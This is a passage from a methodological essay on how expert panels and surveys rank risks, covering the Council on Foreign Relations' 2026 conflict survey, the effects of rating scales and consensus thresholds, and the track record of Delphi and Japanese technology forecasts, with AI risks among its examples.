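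The minority may also be the people who know most. Suppose ten security experts rate the severity of an AI-assisted attack with an engineered virus. The three who have worked on biological weapons choose 5, and the other seven choose 2. Only 30 per cent gave a high rating, so the item fails under all three rules. The specialists could be wrong, perhaps because people overrate the dangers they study. But a count of ratings can't show who is right, and deleting the item means nobody will look into it.

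Conveners of risk panels could reverse the veto and keep any item that more than 10 per cent of the panel rate at the top of the severity scale. The list would be longer, and a determined faction could protect its favourite item. These drawbacks seem tolerable if staying on the list means only that an item is examined more closely, not that it is ranked highly.

Another option is to report failed items as divergence, as McCabe and colleagues did. They published all 16 statements that fell short, with the percentage for each, and described them as areas where practice varies or experts are uncertain. For example, about 68 per cent of the panel agreed that a psychologist can diagnose intellectual disability without a definite IQ score if other evidence points that way. A health service writing a policy on this would want to know that its specialists are split.

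The label "divergence" can mislead, though. Only 21 per cent of the same panel agreed that trainee psychologists should not carry out these assessments. If most of the others disagreed, the panel was close to a consensus that trainees may do them, but they may instead have had no view, and the percentage alone doesn't distinguish the two. Conveners who report divergence should publish the number of people who chose each answer. For a risk, they should also say whether panellists disagreed about its probability or about the harm it would do. Readers of a ranking should also check whether any items were left out of parts of the report. Saeri and colleagues, for example, left their item on the welfare of AI systems out of their main figures.

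### How the Preventive Priorities Survey picks thirty conflicts

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, removes items from its Preventive Priorities Survey before the experts rate anything. The survey is the best-documented yearly survey on instability, and has run since 2008 to help US officials decide which conflicts deserve their attention in the coming year. The 2026 edition is still the newest as of early December 2026. The 2027 edition isn't late, since Defense One's *Conflicts to watch in 2026* (2025) announced the current edition last December, and the launch event for the previous one was in mid-January.

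Stares (2025), who directs the survey, describes its three stages in *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026*. In October 2025 his staff asked the public on social media to suggest possible conflicts. With help from the Council's regional experts, they cut the suggestions to thirty "contingencies", specific events that they thought plausible in 2026 and potentially harmful to US interests. Stares does not say how many suggestions came in or what rule the staff used to choose among them.

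In November they sent the thirty to about 15,000 officials, foreign policy experts and academics. About 620 replied, or roughly 4 per cent. With so few replies, the results may lean towards people who care strongly about particular conflicts, and Stares gives no breakdown of who answered. Each respondent rated every contingency as high, moderate or low on two questions, using these definitions:

| Rating | Likelihood in 2026 | Impact on US interests |
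|---|---|---|
| High | Probable to highly likely | A direct threat to US territory, a treaty ally or a vital interest, so a US military response is likely |
| Moderate | An even chance | An indirect threat to US territory, or an effect on a strategically important country that is not a treaty ally |
| Low | Improbable to highly unlikely | An effect on a country of limited strategic importance, possibly with severe humanitarian consequences |

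In the last stage, the staff scored the answers and sorted the contingencies into three tiers based on their combined likelihood and impact.

| Tier | Likelihood | Impact | Contingencies for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | West Bank; Gaza; Russia–Ukraine war; US strikes in Venezuela; political violence in the United States |
| I | Moderate | High | Iran and Israel; AI-enabled cyberattack; Taiwan Strait; Russia and NATO; North Korea |
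| II | High | Low | Sudan; Haiti; South Sudan |
| II | Moderate | Moderate | Somalia; Yemen; Lebanon; Syria; India and Pakistan |
| II | Low | High | US strikes in Mexico; South China Sea |
| III | Moderate | Low | Sahel; Nigeria; Democratic Republic of Congo; Bangladesh; Myanmar; Ecuador; Ethiopia and Eritrea; Mozambique; Afghanistan and Pakistan; Cameroon |

This design avoids the main fault of agree-disagree statements by asking about likelihood and impact separately and defining the answers. It also makes clear whose interests count. Respondents rated an escalation of the civil war in Sudan, with more mass atrocities, as the most likely of all thirty contingencies, but it ranked in Tier II because Sudan has limited strategic importance to the United States. A ranking by expected deaths would probably be very different.

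The likelihood scale has no option between highly unlikely and an even chance, so respondents have to round a 30 per cent chance up or down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Takeaways From CFR's 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment* (2025) puts 28 of the 30 contingencies at a 50 per cent chance or higher. The answers don't fully support that, since some people who chose "moderate" may have had a figure well below 50 per cent in mind.

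Many contingencies are also chains of events. In the one on North Korea, new nuclear tests raise tensions and set off an armed confrontation that draws in the United States and other powers. Respondents gave it a moderate likelihood, or an even chance. Even if the tests, the fighting and the entry of outside powers each had an 80 per cent chance once the previous step had happened, the chance of all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. It is hard to believe that hundreds of experts thought every step so likely. Many of them may have been rating how worried they were about North Korea. Stares also seems to read the items loosely. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Risk Report for 2026* (2025), he estimated that about nine of the ten or so top concerns for 2025 had happened, judging by the area of concern and not by the exact events.

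The survey also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. Stares publishes one likelihood rating and one impact rating for each contingency, so a "moderate" could come from a panel that mostly chose "moderate" or from one split between "high" and "low". A single published rating can therefore hide a dispute, just as a retention rule can by deleting the disputed item.

The 2026 edition added a question about where the United States could do most to prevent or manage a conflict, and 336 experts made suggestions. Ukraine came first with 112 mentions. The West Bank had only 20, although it and Gaza held the top two places in the main ranking. Sudan had 30, more than most of the Tier I contingencies. These counts might be more useful than the tiers to an official deciding where to focus effort.

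### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 lists

The list always has thirty contingencies, so the staff can add one only by removing another. For 2026, they removed six, added six and rewrote eight.

| Dropped (2025 tier) | Added (2026 tier) | Rewritten (2025 tier, then 2026 tier) |
|---|---|---|
| Russian provocations in eastern Europe outside NATO (I) | US strikes in Venezuela (I) | Russia–Ukraine war (I, I) |
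| Conflict within Afghanistan (II) | Russia and NATO (I) | Iran and Israel (I, I) |
| Turkey and Kurdish armed groups (II) | Syria (II) | United States and Mexico (I, II) |
| Civil conflict in Ethiopia (III) | South Sudan (II) | Lebanon (I, II) |
| Civil conflict in Libya (III) | Ecuador (III) | Sudan (II, II) |
| Western Balkans (III) | Cameroon (III) | Somalia (II, II) |
| | | Yemen (II, II) |
| | | Ethiopia and its neighbours (III, III) |

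The staff decided which contingencies to drop, and they did not base this on low ratings. They dropped Russian provocations in countries such as Georgia and Moldova, which respondents had put in the top tier a year earlier. Stares says only that the subject did not merit inclusion this time, although a new contingency on clashes between Russia and NATO covered part of it. The reason for dropping the Turkish conflict is clearer, since the main Kurdish armed group had begun to disarm. Respondents had no chance to confirm or reject either decision.

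Respondents have one way to influence the next list, which is to write in concerns that the thirty contingencies leave out. The Council on Foreign Relations publishes those that several people name. Four of the six additions for 2026 concern countries that appeared among the write-ins in its *Preventive Priorities Survey 2025* (2025): Ecuador, South Sudan, Syria and Venezuela. The match is loose for Venezuela, because the earlier concern was repression and refugees, while the new contingency is American military strikes.

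Rewriting makes it harder to compare one year with the next. Mexico was in Tier I in 2025 and Tier II in 2026, but the two contingencies described different events. The first was about US forces at the border causing a humanitarian crisis among migrants, and the second is about US strikes on criminal groups inside Mexico. Respondents thought the first highly likely and the second unlikely, but they could have held both opinions in both years. Ukraine stayed in Tier I, but its contingency changed from Russian gains leading to a ceasefire on Moscow's terms to heavier attacks by each side on the other's cities and infrastructure.

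The wording can also become outdated quickly. Stares told the French magazine L'Express that his staff had written the Ukraine contingency in late October, when a ceasefire looked remote (interview translated in Fakti.bg's *2026 could be the world's most dangerous year since 1945*). Serious talks resumed shortly afterwards.

More contingencies changed than the eight that Stares lists as significantly revised. The one on India and Pakistan went from renewed tensions and a broken ceasefire to renewed armed conflict, a more serious event, but it is not on the list. Neither is the contingency on cyberattacks, the only one of the thirty that mentions AI.

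### Why AI appears only once

In 2025 the contingency was a highly disruptive cyberattack on critical US infrastructure by a state or some other group. For 2026 the staff specified that the attack would be AI-enabled, which Stares described in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast as a "slight tweak" to reflect growing concern. The change is bigger than that, because AI-enabled attacks are only a subset of cyberattacks. The new event therefore cannot be likelier than the old one over the same period, and it should be less likely unless attackers are almost certain to use AI.

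Respondents rated both versions as moderately likely and high impact. They may have assumed that any serious attacker now uses AI, lowered their estimates by too little to show on a three-step scale, or rated the danger of cyberattacks in general. If an attack does happen, investigators may find it hard to tell whether AI made it possible, and therefore whether the event on the list occurred.

Stares excludes broad trends such as global warming, demographic change and technological developments from the survey because their effects are too hard to judge over twelve months. He also leaves out earthquakes, severe weather, public health crises and the deaths of particular leaders because he considers their likelihood inherently unpredictable. The first exclusion makes sense because "technological developments" is not an event, and nobody could say at the end of the year whether it had occurred,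 whereas a cyberattack fits the format because it has an attacker, a target and a date.

The second exclusion is harder to defend. The survey has asked about a massive cyberattack for years, even though Stares conceded in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the likelihood of one is very hard to assess. Seismologists, by contrast, can use long records to estimate how often large earthquakes strike a region.

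Turning a trend into a single event also leaves out most of the trend. AI could speed up military decisions in a crisis over Taiwan or help spread false reports during unrest in the United States. Respondents who expect this can raise their ratings for those contingencies, but readers of the results can't know that AI was the reason. The one contingency that names AI has a state or other group as the attacker, so it is a non-autonomous AI risk. When the podcast's host joked that AI going rogue had not made the list, Stares replied "Not this year". His greatest worry about AI, that it could help people design dangerous new pathogens, isn't among the thirty either. The respondents never rated these dangers, so readers can't tell from the tiers how serious the experts think they are.

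A survey can include broad dangers if it asks about a longer period. The United Nations' 2026 Global Risk Report draws on about 1,300 responses from people in government, business, research and civil society, who assessed 28 risks. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* reports that the 28 included technological threats and that AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America. Respondents also said when they expected a risk to affect a significant share of humanity. For large-scale war, 36 per cent expected this within a year and 76 per cent within seven years, so a survey covering only the next twelve months would miss much of the concern. However, such broad items are too loosely defined to check against later events. The UN report acknowledges this kind of limit in its statement, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears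 of major war* (2026), that the rankings "measure perceptions of risk".

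## How the scale and the consensus threshold change the ranking

After settling the list of items, conveners must choose a scale, a way to summarise the answers and a consensus threshold. Each choice can change which item ranks first, even if no panellist changes their opinion.

Suppose ten panellists rate two items from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). All ten give item A a 4. Seven give item B a 5 and the other three give it a 1.

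| Summary of the ratings | Item A | Item B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.8 | A |
| Share who agree (4 or 5) | 100% | 70% | A |
| Median | 4 | 5 | B |
| Share who strongly agree (5) | 0% | 70% | B |

B's median would be 5 whether its three opponents chose 1 or 4, so the median doesn't show how strongly they object. Stevens's test for ordinal scales doesn't settle which item should lead, because the three statistics in the table other than the mean all pass it but don't all put the same item first. As with retention rules, the better choice depends on the purpose. A suits a clinical guideline, and B suits a search for serious dangers.

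The same reversal occurs in real data. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. One was that companies should release powerful models in stages, starting with few users. Another was that they should not publish a powerful model for anyone to download unless they can show that this is safe.

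| Summary of the ratings | Release in stages | Limit on publishing models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (from −2 to 2) | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Share who agree | 92% | 84% |
| Median | 1 | 2 |
| Share who strongly agree | 49% | 57% |

Two people disagreed with staged release, and seven disagreed with the limit on publishing models. But the limit had more enthusiastic supporters, so it leads in the two lower rows.

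Conveners also have to decide how to treat "I don't know" answers. Schuett and colleagues left them out of the means but included them in the total when calculating percentages. They found that 78 per cent of the panel agreed that companies should follow information security standards, and 80 per cent agreed that companies should increase the computing power of their largest training runs only gradually. Seven people answered "I don't know" about the standards and two about training runs. Without them, the shares become 91 and 84 per cent, and the order reverses. The effect could be large on a risk panel, where few members may know anything about a specialised subject such as engineered viruses. Counting "I don't know" as a failure to agree will make specialised risks rank lower because they are unfamiliar.

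### Three, five or nine points

*Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies* (Lange, Kopkow and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of scale length among patients awaiting a knee replacement at five German hospitals. Each patient rated 19 possible goals of the operation, such as less pain or better walking, on three scales in the same questionnaire. The researchers randomised the order of the scales and the goals. The results below come from the first questionnaire and cover the 87 patients who also completed a second one.

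| Scale | Answers counted as agreement | Goals above 70% | Above 75% | Above 80% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three points | "Main goal" | 15 | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| Five points | "Very important" | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Nine points | 7, 8 or 9 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 11 |

At the 75 per cent threshold that Lange and colleagues chose, the patients agreed on 14, 6 or 15 goals, depending on the scale. With thresholds from 70 to 80 per cent, the number ranged from 1 to 16.

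The order of the goals changed much less than the number that met the consensus threshold. The same four goals ranked lowest on every scale, with a better sex life last. Goals higher up moved more. The durability of the artificial joint tied for fifth on the five-point scale but for twelfth on the other two. On the nine-point scale, 98 per cent of patients rated quality of life as important and 90 per cent rated durability as important. On the five-point scale, 74 per cent did so for quality of life and 76 per cent for durability. A convener using the five-point scale and a 75 per cent threshold would therefore have kept durability and dropped quality of life.

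That last reversal is fragile, because two patients account for the gap on the five-point scale, and quality of life led on all three scales in the second questionnaire. Patients completed the second questionnaire between two days and two weeks after the first, and by then 12 per cent of answers had changed on the three-point scale, 25 per cent on the five-point scale and 32 per cent on the nine-point scale. A longer scale gives patients more ways to change an answer slightly. When Lange and colleagues merged the nine points into three groups, only 9 per cent of answers had moved to another group. Many of the differences recorded by the extra points therefore did not last two weeks, so small gaps between items on a long scale are not very reliable.

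A second experiment found more consensus on the shorter scale. For *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development*, Remus, Smith and Wuytack (2021) ran a Delphi study to decide what trials of treatments for pelvic girdle pain should measure. They randomly assigned 205 clinicians, researchers, patients and others to a five-point scale (101 people) or a nine-point scale (104), and participants kept the same scale for all three rounds. An outcome reached consensus if at least 70 per cent of the raters in the patient group, and in two of the other four groups, called it important.

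In the first round, 41 of the 53 outcomes (77 per cent) reached consensus on the five-point scale, but only 29 (55 per cent) did on the nine-point scale. After the third round, the counts were 24 and 11. Remus and colleagues calculated that a first-round gap this large would occur by chance about 1 per cent of the time. Their calculation treats the outcomes as independent, but the same people rated all of them, so it overstates the strength of the evidence. The groups were also small. Only five or six policymakers and service providers used each scale, so one person could move that group's result by up to 20 percentage points.

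The scale made less difference to the final list. Eleven people met to discuss the outcomes that had passed on either scale and chose five. All five had passed on the five-point scale, but only four had passed on the nine-point scale, so a study that used only the nine-point scale could have dropped one of them before the meeting.

The two experiments most likely point in opposite directions because the researchers counted different shares of the scale as agreement. Lange and colleagues counted one point out of five and three out of nine, so agreement was easier to reach on the nine-point scale. Remus and colleagues counted two points out of five and three out of nine, so agreement was harder to reach on the nine-point scale. If this explanation is right, counting one point out of three should give similar results to counting three out of nine. Lange and colleagues did find 14 goals above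 the 75 per cent threshold on the three-point scale and 15 on the nine-point scale.

It does not explain everything, since above 90 per cent those two scales gave 4 and 11 goals. The labels may account for this, because the questionnaire defined a "main goal" as one without which the operation would have failed, which is stricter than "important". Remus and colleagues also cite a study by De Meyer and colleagues in which about twice as many outcomes passed on a nine-point scale as on a three-point scale. They suspect that in their own study, some people chose a higher or lower answer because the label on the middle one was unclear.

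Neither experiment used experts on war or AI, so the size of the effect could be different for them. The level of consensus also depends on how many answers count as agreement, which is mostly arithmetic and will apply to any subject. A risk panel that counts both 4 and 5 out of 5 as agreement will usually report more consensus than one that counts only 5, whatever its members believe.

The effect could also build up over the rounds of a Delphi study. In an experiment by Barrios and colleagues, panellists were more likely to move towards the group's view when the feedback showed more than 75 per cent agreement. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review by Schifano and Niederberger (2025) of 287 studies published between 2018 and April 2021, cites this experiment. If a generous definition of agreement takes an item past 75 per cent in the first round, conformity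 may add further support in the second.

The review by Schifano and Niederberger also shows how much freedom conveners have:

- *Scale length.* Researchers used five points in 40 per cent of the studies and nine points in 20 per cent. The rest ranged from two points to 11.
- *Threshold.* Most researchers required 70, 75 or 80 per cent agreement, but the figures ran from 40 to 100 per cent.
- *Answers that count.* Some researchers counted a single answer as agreement and others counted neighbouring answers as well. In 12 per cent of the studies, readers cannot tell which answers counted.
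- *Timing.* In 36 per cent of the studies, the researchers reported that they had defined consensus in advance. In 61 per cent they did not report when they did so.

The timing of these choices matters most, because a researcher who already had the German patients' answers could report agreement on one goal or on 16 and still follow common practice. Conveners can remove that temptation by publishing the scale, the answers that count as agreement and the threshold before anyone rates an item.

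### Acquiescence and double-barrelled statements

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, refer to more than a hundred studies that found it and describe three explanations. Some people agree out of politeness. Others assume that the researcher believes the statement, and defer to someone who seems to know better. A third group takes a shortcut by looking for reasons the statement might be true and stopping at the first one.

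Researchers can detect acquiescence, or agreeing by habit, by giving opposite statements to two random halves of a sample. One half might read that doctors usually discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, and the other half that they rarely do. Without acquiescence, the share who agree with "usually" should about equal the share who disagree with "rarely". If people agree by habit, the first share will be larger.

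Acquiescence can change a ranking only if it affects items differently. This can happen when some items are alarming and others reassuring, because agreement raises the apparent danger of the first kind and lowers that of the second. It can also happen when people agree more readily on subjects they know little about, which Saris and colleagues think possible. A panel made up mostly of computer scientists might then overrate an item about pathogen design because few members know enough to object.

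Experts may be less prone to this than the general public. Schifano and Niederberger point to research suggesting that experts analyse questionnaire items more carefully than people answering opinion polls do. However, half the experts who responded to the survey by Schuett and colleagues finished within 11 minutes, and the average respondent answered about 45 statements, which leaves roughly 15 seconds for each.

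A double-barrelled statement makes two claims but allows only one answer. An example is "Terrorist groups will use AI to design weapons, and governments will be unable to stop them". A panellist who accepts only the first claim may tick "agree", "disagree" or the midpoint. Adding a vivid second claim may also attract more agreement, even though both claims together cannot be more likely to be true than the first alone.

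Schuett and colleagues asked experts about two audiences in a single statement, that companies should report accidents and near misses to "appropriate state actors and other AGI labs" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks). It received 96 per cent agreement. The survey used separate statements for whether companies should notify governments and rival companies before releasing a powerful model, and agreement was 73 per cent for governments and 42 per cent for rivals. The experts distinguished between the two audiences there, and some may have done so for accidents too, but they could not show this when rating the combined statement.

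### When nearly every item scores highly

A ceiling effect occurs when so many people choose the highest answers that the scale can no longer separate the items. Schuett and colleagues' survey shows a clear ceiling effect. They invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The results are now a historical record of expert opinion from a time when outside audits of AI models were still mostly at the planning stage.

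A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements, and average agreement was 85 per cent. Respondents disagreed in only 4.5 per cent of their 2,285 ratings. Seven statements tied for first place with 98 per cent agreement, including those in favour of assessing risks before release and of commissioning outside experts to attack a model to find weaknesses. Ranking the statements by median would produce a 33-way tie for first place, because 33 of the 50 had the highest possible median.

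The seven tied statements still differ in the share of respondents who strongly agreed, from 92 per cent for assessing risks before release to 75 per cent for reviewing research for potential harm before publishing it. With 51 respondents, each person accounts for about two percentage points, so the gap between the top and bottom of this group is probably meaningful, but the order of the items in between may not be.

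Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording contributed to the high agreement. For example, respondents could agree that companies should commission audits without saying who would carry them out, or when. However, Schifano and Niederberger cite work by Markmann and colleagues in which longer and more abstract statements led to more moderate answers. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues could also support all 50 practices without considering which ones a company should pay for first. This suited the survey's purpose, which was to find practices with broad support, not to prioritise them.

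A risk panel will probably have the same problem, because its members often study a danger for a living and the conveners have already removed the items that looked minor. Severity scales can also have a ceiling. If the top category begins at a thousand deaths, a disaster that kills two thousand people gets the same rating as one that kills two billion. To distinguish them, the conveners would need to add categories at the top of the scale, not in the middle, with each covering perhaps ten times as many deaths as the one below, or they could ask members to estimate the number of deaths.

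### Other ways to ask

A direct question has answers that describe the subject itself, such as "negligible" to "catastrophic" for severity. This removes the statement that people might agree with out of habit and makes a low rating easier to interpret. When panellists instead rate their agreement with a statement, one who expects AI to cause an enormous rise in cyberattacks may disagree that it will cause "a moderate rise", and so give the same answer as someone who expects no rise.

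Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey, which interviews large random samples of the public in many countries. Most respondents answered questions on the same three subjects twice, in different formats, with about an hour of other questions in between. Randomly assigned groups received different versions the second time. The researchers used the correlations between answers to estimate the quality of each question on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality here means the share of the variation in answers that came from the opinion the question was meant to measure, rather than from random error or people's habits in using the format.

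| Subject | Countries | Direct question | Agreement with a statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether doctors discuss treatment with patients | 14 | 0.74 | 0.37 with "usually", 0.20 with "rarely" |
| How varied the respondent's work is | 10 | 0.80 | 0.64 (rated from "not at all true" to "very true") |
| Admitting immigrants of a different ethnic group | 23 | 0.89, or 0.77 when repeated | 0.51 with five points, 0.47 with seven |
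| Effect of immigration on the economy | 23 | 0.76 | 0.44 with five points, 0.27 with seven, 0.21 with 11 |

The direct questions did much better, and adding points to the agreement scales made them worse. Earlier comparisons had given mixed results, but these experiments were much larger. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) mention in *Much ado about acquiescence* that the American National Election Study has also adopted direct questions. A later literature review, *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, also concludes that direct questions measure better. Four of the five works it cites on this point are by Saris, Revilla or Krosnick, who all worked on the experiments above, so they provide less independent support than their number suggests.

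The one exception among the 12 subjects, how often doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, is also the most relevant to risk. The direct question scored only 0.21 for quality, while the statement with "usually" scored 0.48. Saris and colleagues think that respondents did not know what doctors were hiding. Experts who rate unprecedented dangers may also lack the knowledge to answer, which a better question format cannot fix. Quality in these experiments also refers only to how well an answer reflects the respondent's opinion, so a direct question will record an expert's opinion of a risk more faithfully even when that opinion is wrong.

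Forced ranking removes the ceiling because each panellist has to put the items in order, and only one can be first. Q-sorting is a looser version in which panellists sort items into a grid with a fixed number of places at each level. Neither method leaves room for acquiescence, because panellists don't rate their agreement with statements. Both require each panellist to compare every item with every other, including those outside the panellist's field. Ranks also don't show how far apart items are, so the top two risks could be almost equal or a thousand times apart. If every risk became ten times worse, the order would stay the same.

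A retention rule that removes a low-ranked item can also change which item comes first in the combined ranking. Suppose three panellists rank three risks in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. The average ranks are 1.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.6 for C, so B comes first. If the conveners had removed C beforehand as the least serious, three panellists would have ranked A first and two would have ranked B first. The averages would then be 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B, so A would come first.

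Best-worst choices suit long lists because people usually find it easier to pick out extremes than to order a whole list. Each panellist sees a few risks at a time, perhaps four, and picks the most and the least severe. For a list of 24 risks, a panellist could work through 24 sets of four and see each risk four times. A risk's score is the number of times panellists picked it as most severe minus the number of times they picked it as least severe, all divided by the number of times it appeared. A risk that appeared four times and was picked three times as most severe and never as least severe would score 0.75. The method also spreads out the scores even if all the risks are alarming.

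Best-worst scores are still relative, and asking for the most "important" risk would be as ambiguous here as on a rating scale. Best-worst choices are most useful to a risk panel for breaking ties among items that all have high ratings. They cannot replace estimates of probability and harm, which show how large each risk is as well as which is larger.

Publishing the number of people who chose each answer helps readers interpret disputed items and check a ranking. Schuett and colleagues published these counts, so readers can find the reversals in their results. The counts also show which parts of the order are secure. For example, assessing risks before release had more support than staged release at every step of the scale. Staged release and the limit on publishing models each led at different steps, and conveners could report such pairs as unresolved instead of giving them separate ranks.

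## Whether rated forecasts have come true

Researchers have tested expert panels often on facts that anyone can look up, occasionally on new technologies, and hardly ever on rankings of danger.

### Questions with answers in an almanac

In 1968 Dalkey and his RAND colleagues paid students, most of them from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate figures they were unlikely to know but could reason about. The students estimated, for example, how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965 and how many suicides the United States had reported in 1967. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. A group typically answered 20 questions, saw the median and the range of the middle half of its answers to each, and answered again.

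Two students' first answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. The second answers were closer together, and more often than not the group's median moved nearer to the truth, but accuracy improved much less than agreement did.

Dalkey also compared questionnaires with discussion. Two groups of five graduate students each answered half of 20 questions by discussion and the other half by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions, and the discussion group's answer was closer on seven. This is weak evidence that questionnaires are more accurate, because if the methods were equally good, one or the other would still win on at least 13 of 20 questions about a quarter of the time. In a second experiment, 23 people answered alone, saw the group's results and answered again, then talked in twos and threes before giving a final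 answer. Seeing the results improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four. Talking then improved it on nine and worsened it on eight.

Dalkey reports the test closest to real forecasting, in which a researcher named Campbell had graduate students predict 16 economic indices a short time ahead. Some groups used Delphi, and others could work however they liked. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 indices and the other groups' forecasts on two. Campbell then brought the teams together to discuss a few of the indices. Discussion worsened the former Delphi groups' answers in seven cases out of nine but improved the other groups' answers in six out of nine.

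Dalkey's data also show that, on average, the error of the median grew in proportion to the spread of the answers, so a wide spread is a reason to doubt the median. But spread was a weak guide to the error on any single question, with a correlation of only 0.26. The errors were also larger than random scatter around the true answer would produce, so the students tended to be wrong in the same direction. This means a panel with a shared bias can agree closely on an answer that is far from the truth.

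Skill was hard to separate from luck. Over 20 questions, the best students were wrong by an average factor of about 1.6 and the worst by about 8. But when Dalkey's team randomly reassigned the students' answers to imaginary students, the scores were spread almost as widely, except among the worst performers. This is a problem for methods such as Cooke's, which weight experts by their scores on questions with known answers, because a short test may reliably identify the worst experts but not the best.

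Later experiments favoured Delphi more clearly. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the studies that had compared Delphi with other group methods.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging separate answers | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |
| Other structured methods | No consistent advantage | | |

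This count treats a narrow win the same as a large one. Still, a result as lopsided as 12 to two suggests that a second round with feedback usually helps. The last row suggests that much of the benefit comes from having some structure, and that conveners don't have to use Delphi.

### Fifty years of Japanese technology forecasts

Japan has surveyed experts about future science and technology roughly every five years since 1971. The organisers list hundreds of possible developments, which they call topics, and ask how important each one is and when in the next 30 years it will happen. No other country has such a long unbroken series, but researchers elsewhere have looked back at single programmes. For example, *The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) examines British experts' estimates.

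For the ninth survey, 12 expert panels judged whether each topic in the first five surveys had been fully realised, partly realised or not realised by the end of 2009. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70 per cent had been at least partly realised.

Partial successes make up most of that figure. In its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research institute, compared the five surveys about 20 years after each one.

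| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

On average, 19 per cent of a survey's topics were fully realised, and the share fell with every survey. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the experts got worse at forecasting. From the third survey onwards, more topics were about a technology coming into widespread use, and assessors often rate a topic "partly" realised when they have to judge how widespread a use is. Some partly realised topics also become fully realised later.

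However, "partly realised" can mean very little. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that the assessors thought had been realised more than five years early, all of them only partly. One was AI technology that imitates the brain's thought processes, which the experts had expected in 2017. Another, expected in 2016, was technological advances that help bring the Earth's heat budget into balance. It is unclear why the assessors judged in 2009 that this second topic had been partly realised.

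The assessors also didn't compare the predicted year with the actual one, because the actual year is often hard to determine. They judged only whether a development had happened, so one that arrived 15 years late counts as a success. Some predicted dates kept moving later. In 1977 the experts expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. In 1992 they expected it by 2007 or 2011, depending on which group answered, and in the ninth survey they expected general clinical use in 2032. Other predicted dates were much too late. Shortly before the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, the experts predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become possible in 2015.

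The Institute for Future Engineering later made a more careful check of 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, described in its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022). Staff first looked for public evidence such as press releases and news reports, then sent the topics they couldn't settle to a network of experts, and had specialists review the verdicts. This partly addresses Sackman's complaint that such checks only compare opinion with more opinion. Again about 70 per cent of the topics had been at least partly realised, even though 147 of them were included because they had failed the earlier check. The institute's summary gives no separate figures for full and partial realisation.

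The 70 per cent of topics that were at least partly realised is weak evidence of the experts' skill, because no comparison group of laypeople, or of experts working alone, judged the same topics. Someone who knew no science would also have been right 70 per cent of the time by predicting that every topic would be at least partly realised. Better evidence of skill is that topics the experts expected early were realised more often than those they expected late, so they could at least roughly tell near developments from distant ones.

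Yokoo found that topics with low importance ratings were generally realised less often. But the Institute for Future Engineering reported that many of the topics rated most important in the 1971 survey were still unrealised. Neither finding shows whether the ratings were right, because a development can be important even if it never happens.

The ratings also changed little when the experts saw each other's answers. For the tenth survey, 4,309 experts assessed 932 topics in 2014, and 1,933 of them answered again after seeing the results. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that the median date moved for about a fifth of the topics, usually to two or three years later. But the experts left 96 per cent of their importance ratings unchanged. If feedback makes a panel more accurate by getting people to revise their numbers, as in Dalkey's experiments,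 it can't have improved these importance ratings much.

Yokoo and Koshiba also give an example of a median obscuring a minority view. A few months before physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986, some respondents wrote that such materials might come early. The published result reflected the majority view and did not show these responses.

A realisation rate also doesn't reflect what the organisers left out. *Trends in Science and Technology Forecasting from a Search of Delphi Surveys on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence* (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025, title translated) counts the topics that mention AI by name. There were 13 in 1987 and 14 in 1992, but only one in 2005 and none in 2010. Within a few years neural networks had transformed the field, and the count rose to six in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. Some earlier topics may have described AI in other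 words, but the 2010 survey could have a perfect realisation rate without any topic that names AI.

### Why a technology's arrival does not confirm a risk ranking

The 1971 survey included a worldwide computer network for booking transport and hotels, which the experts expected by 1980. They were right about the network but wrong about the date. The topic did not cover stolen card numbers or ransomware, and even an expert who foresaw the network perfectly could have missed both. Similarly, with AI, people who correctly predicted that computers would learn to imitate voices did not necessarily predict how much money criminals would steal using imitated voices, which is what a risk ranking depends on.

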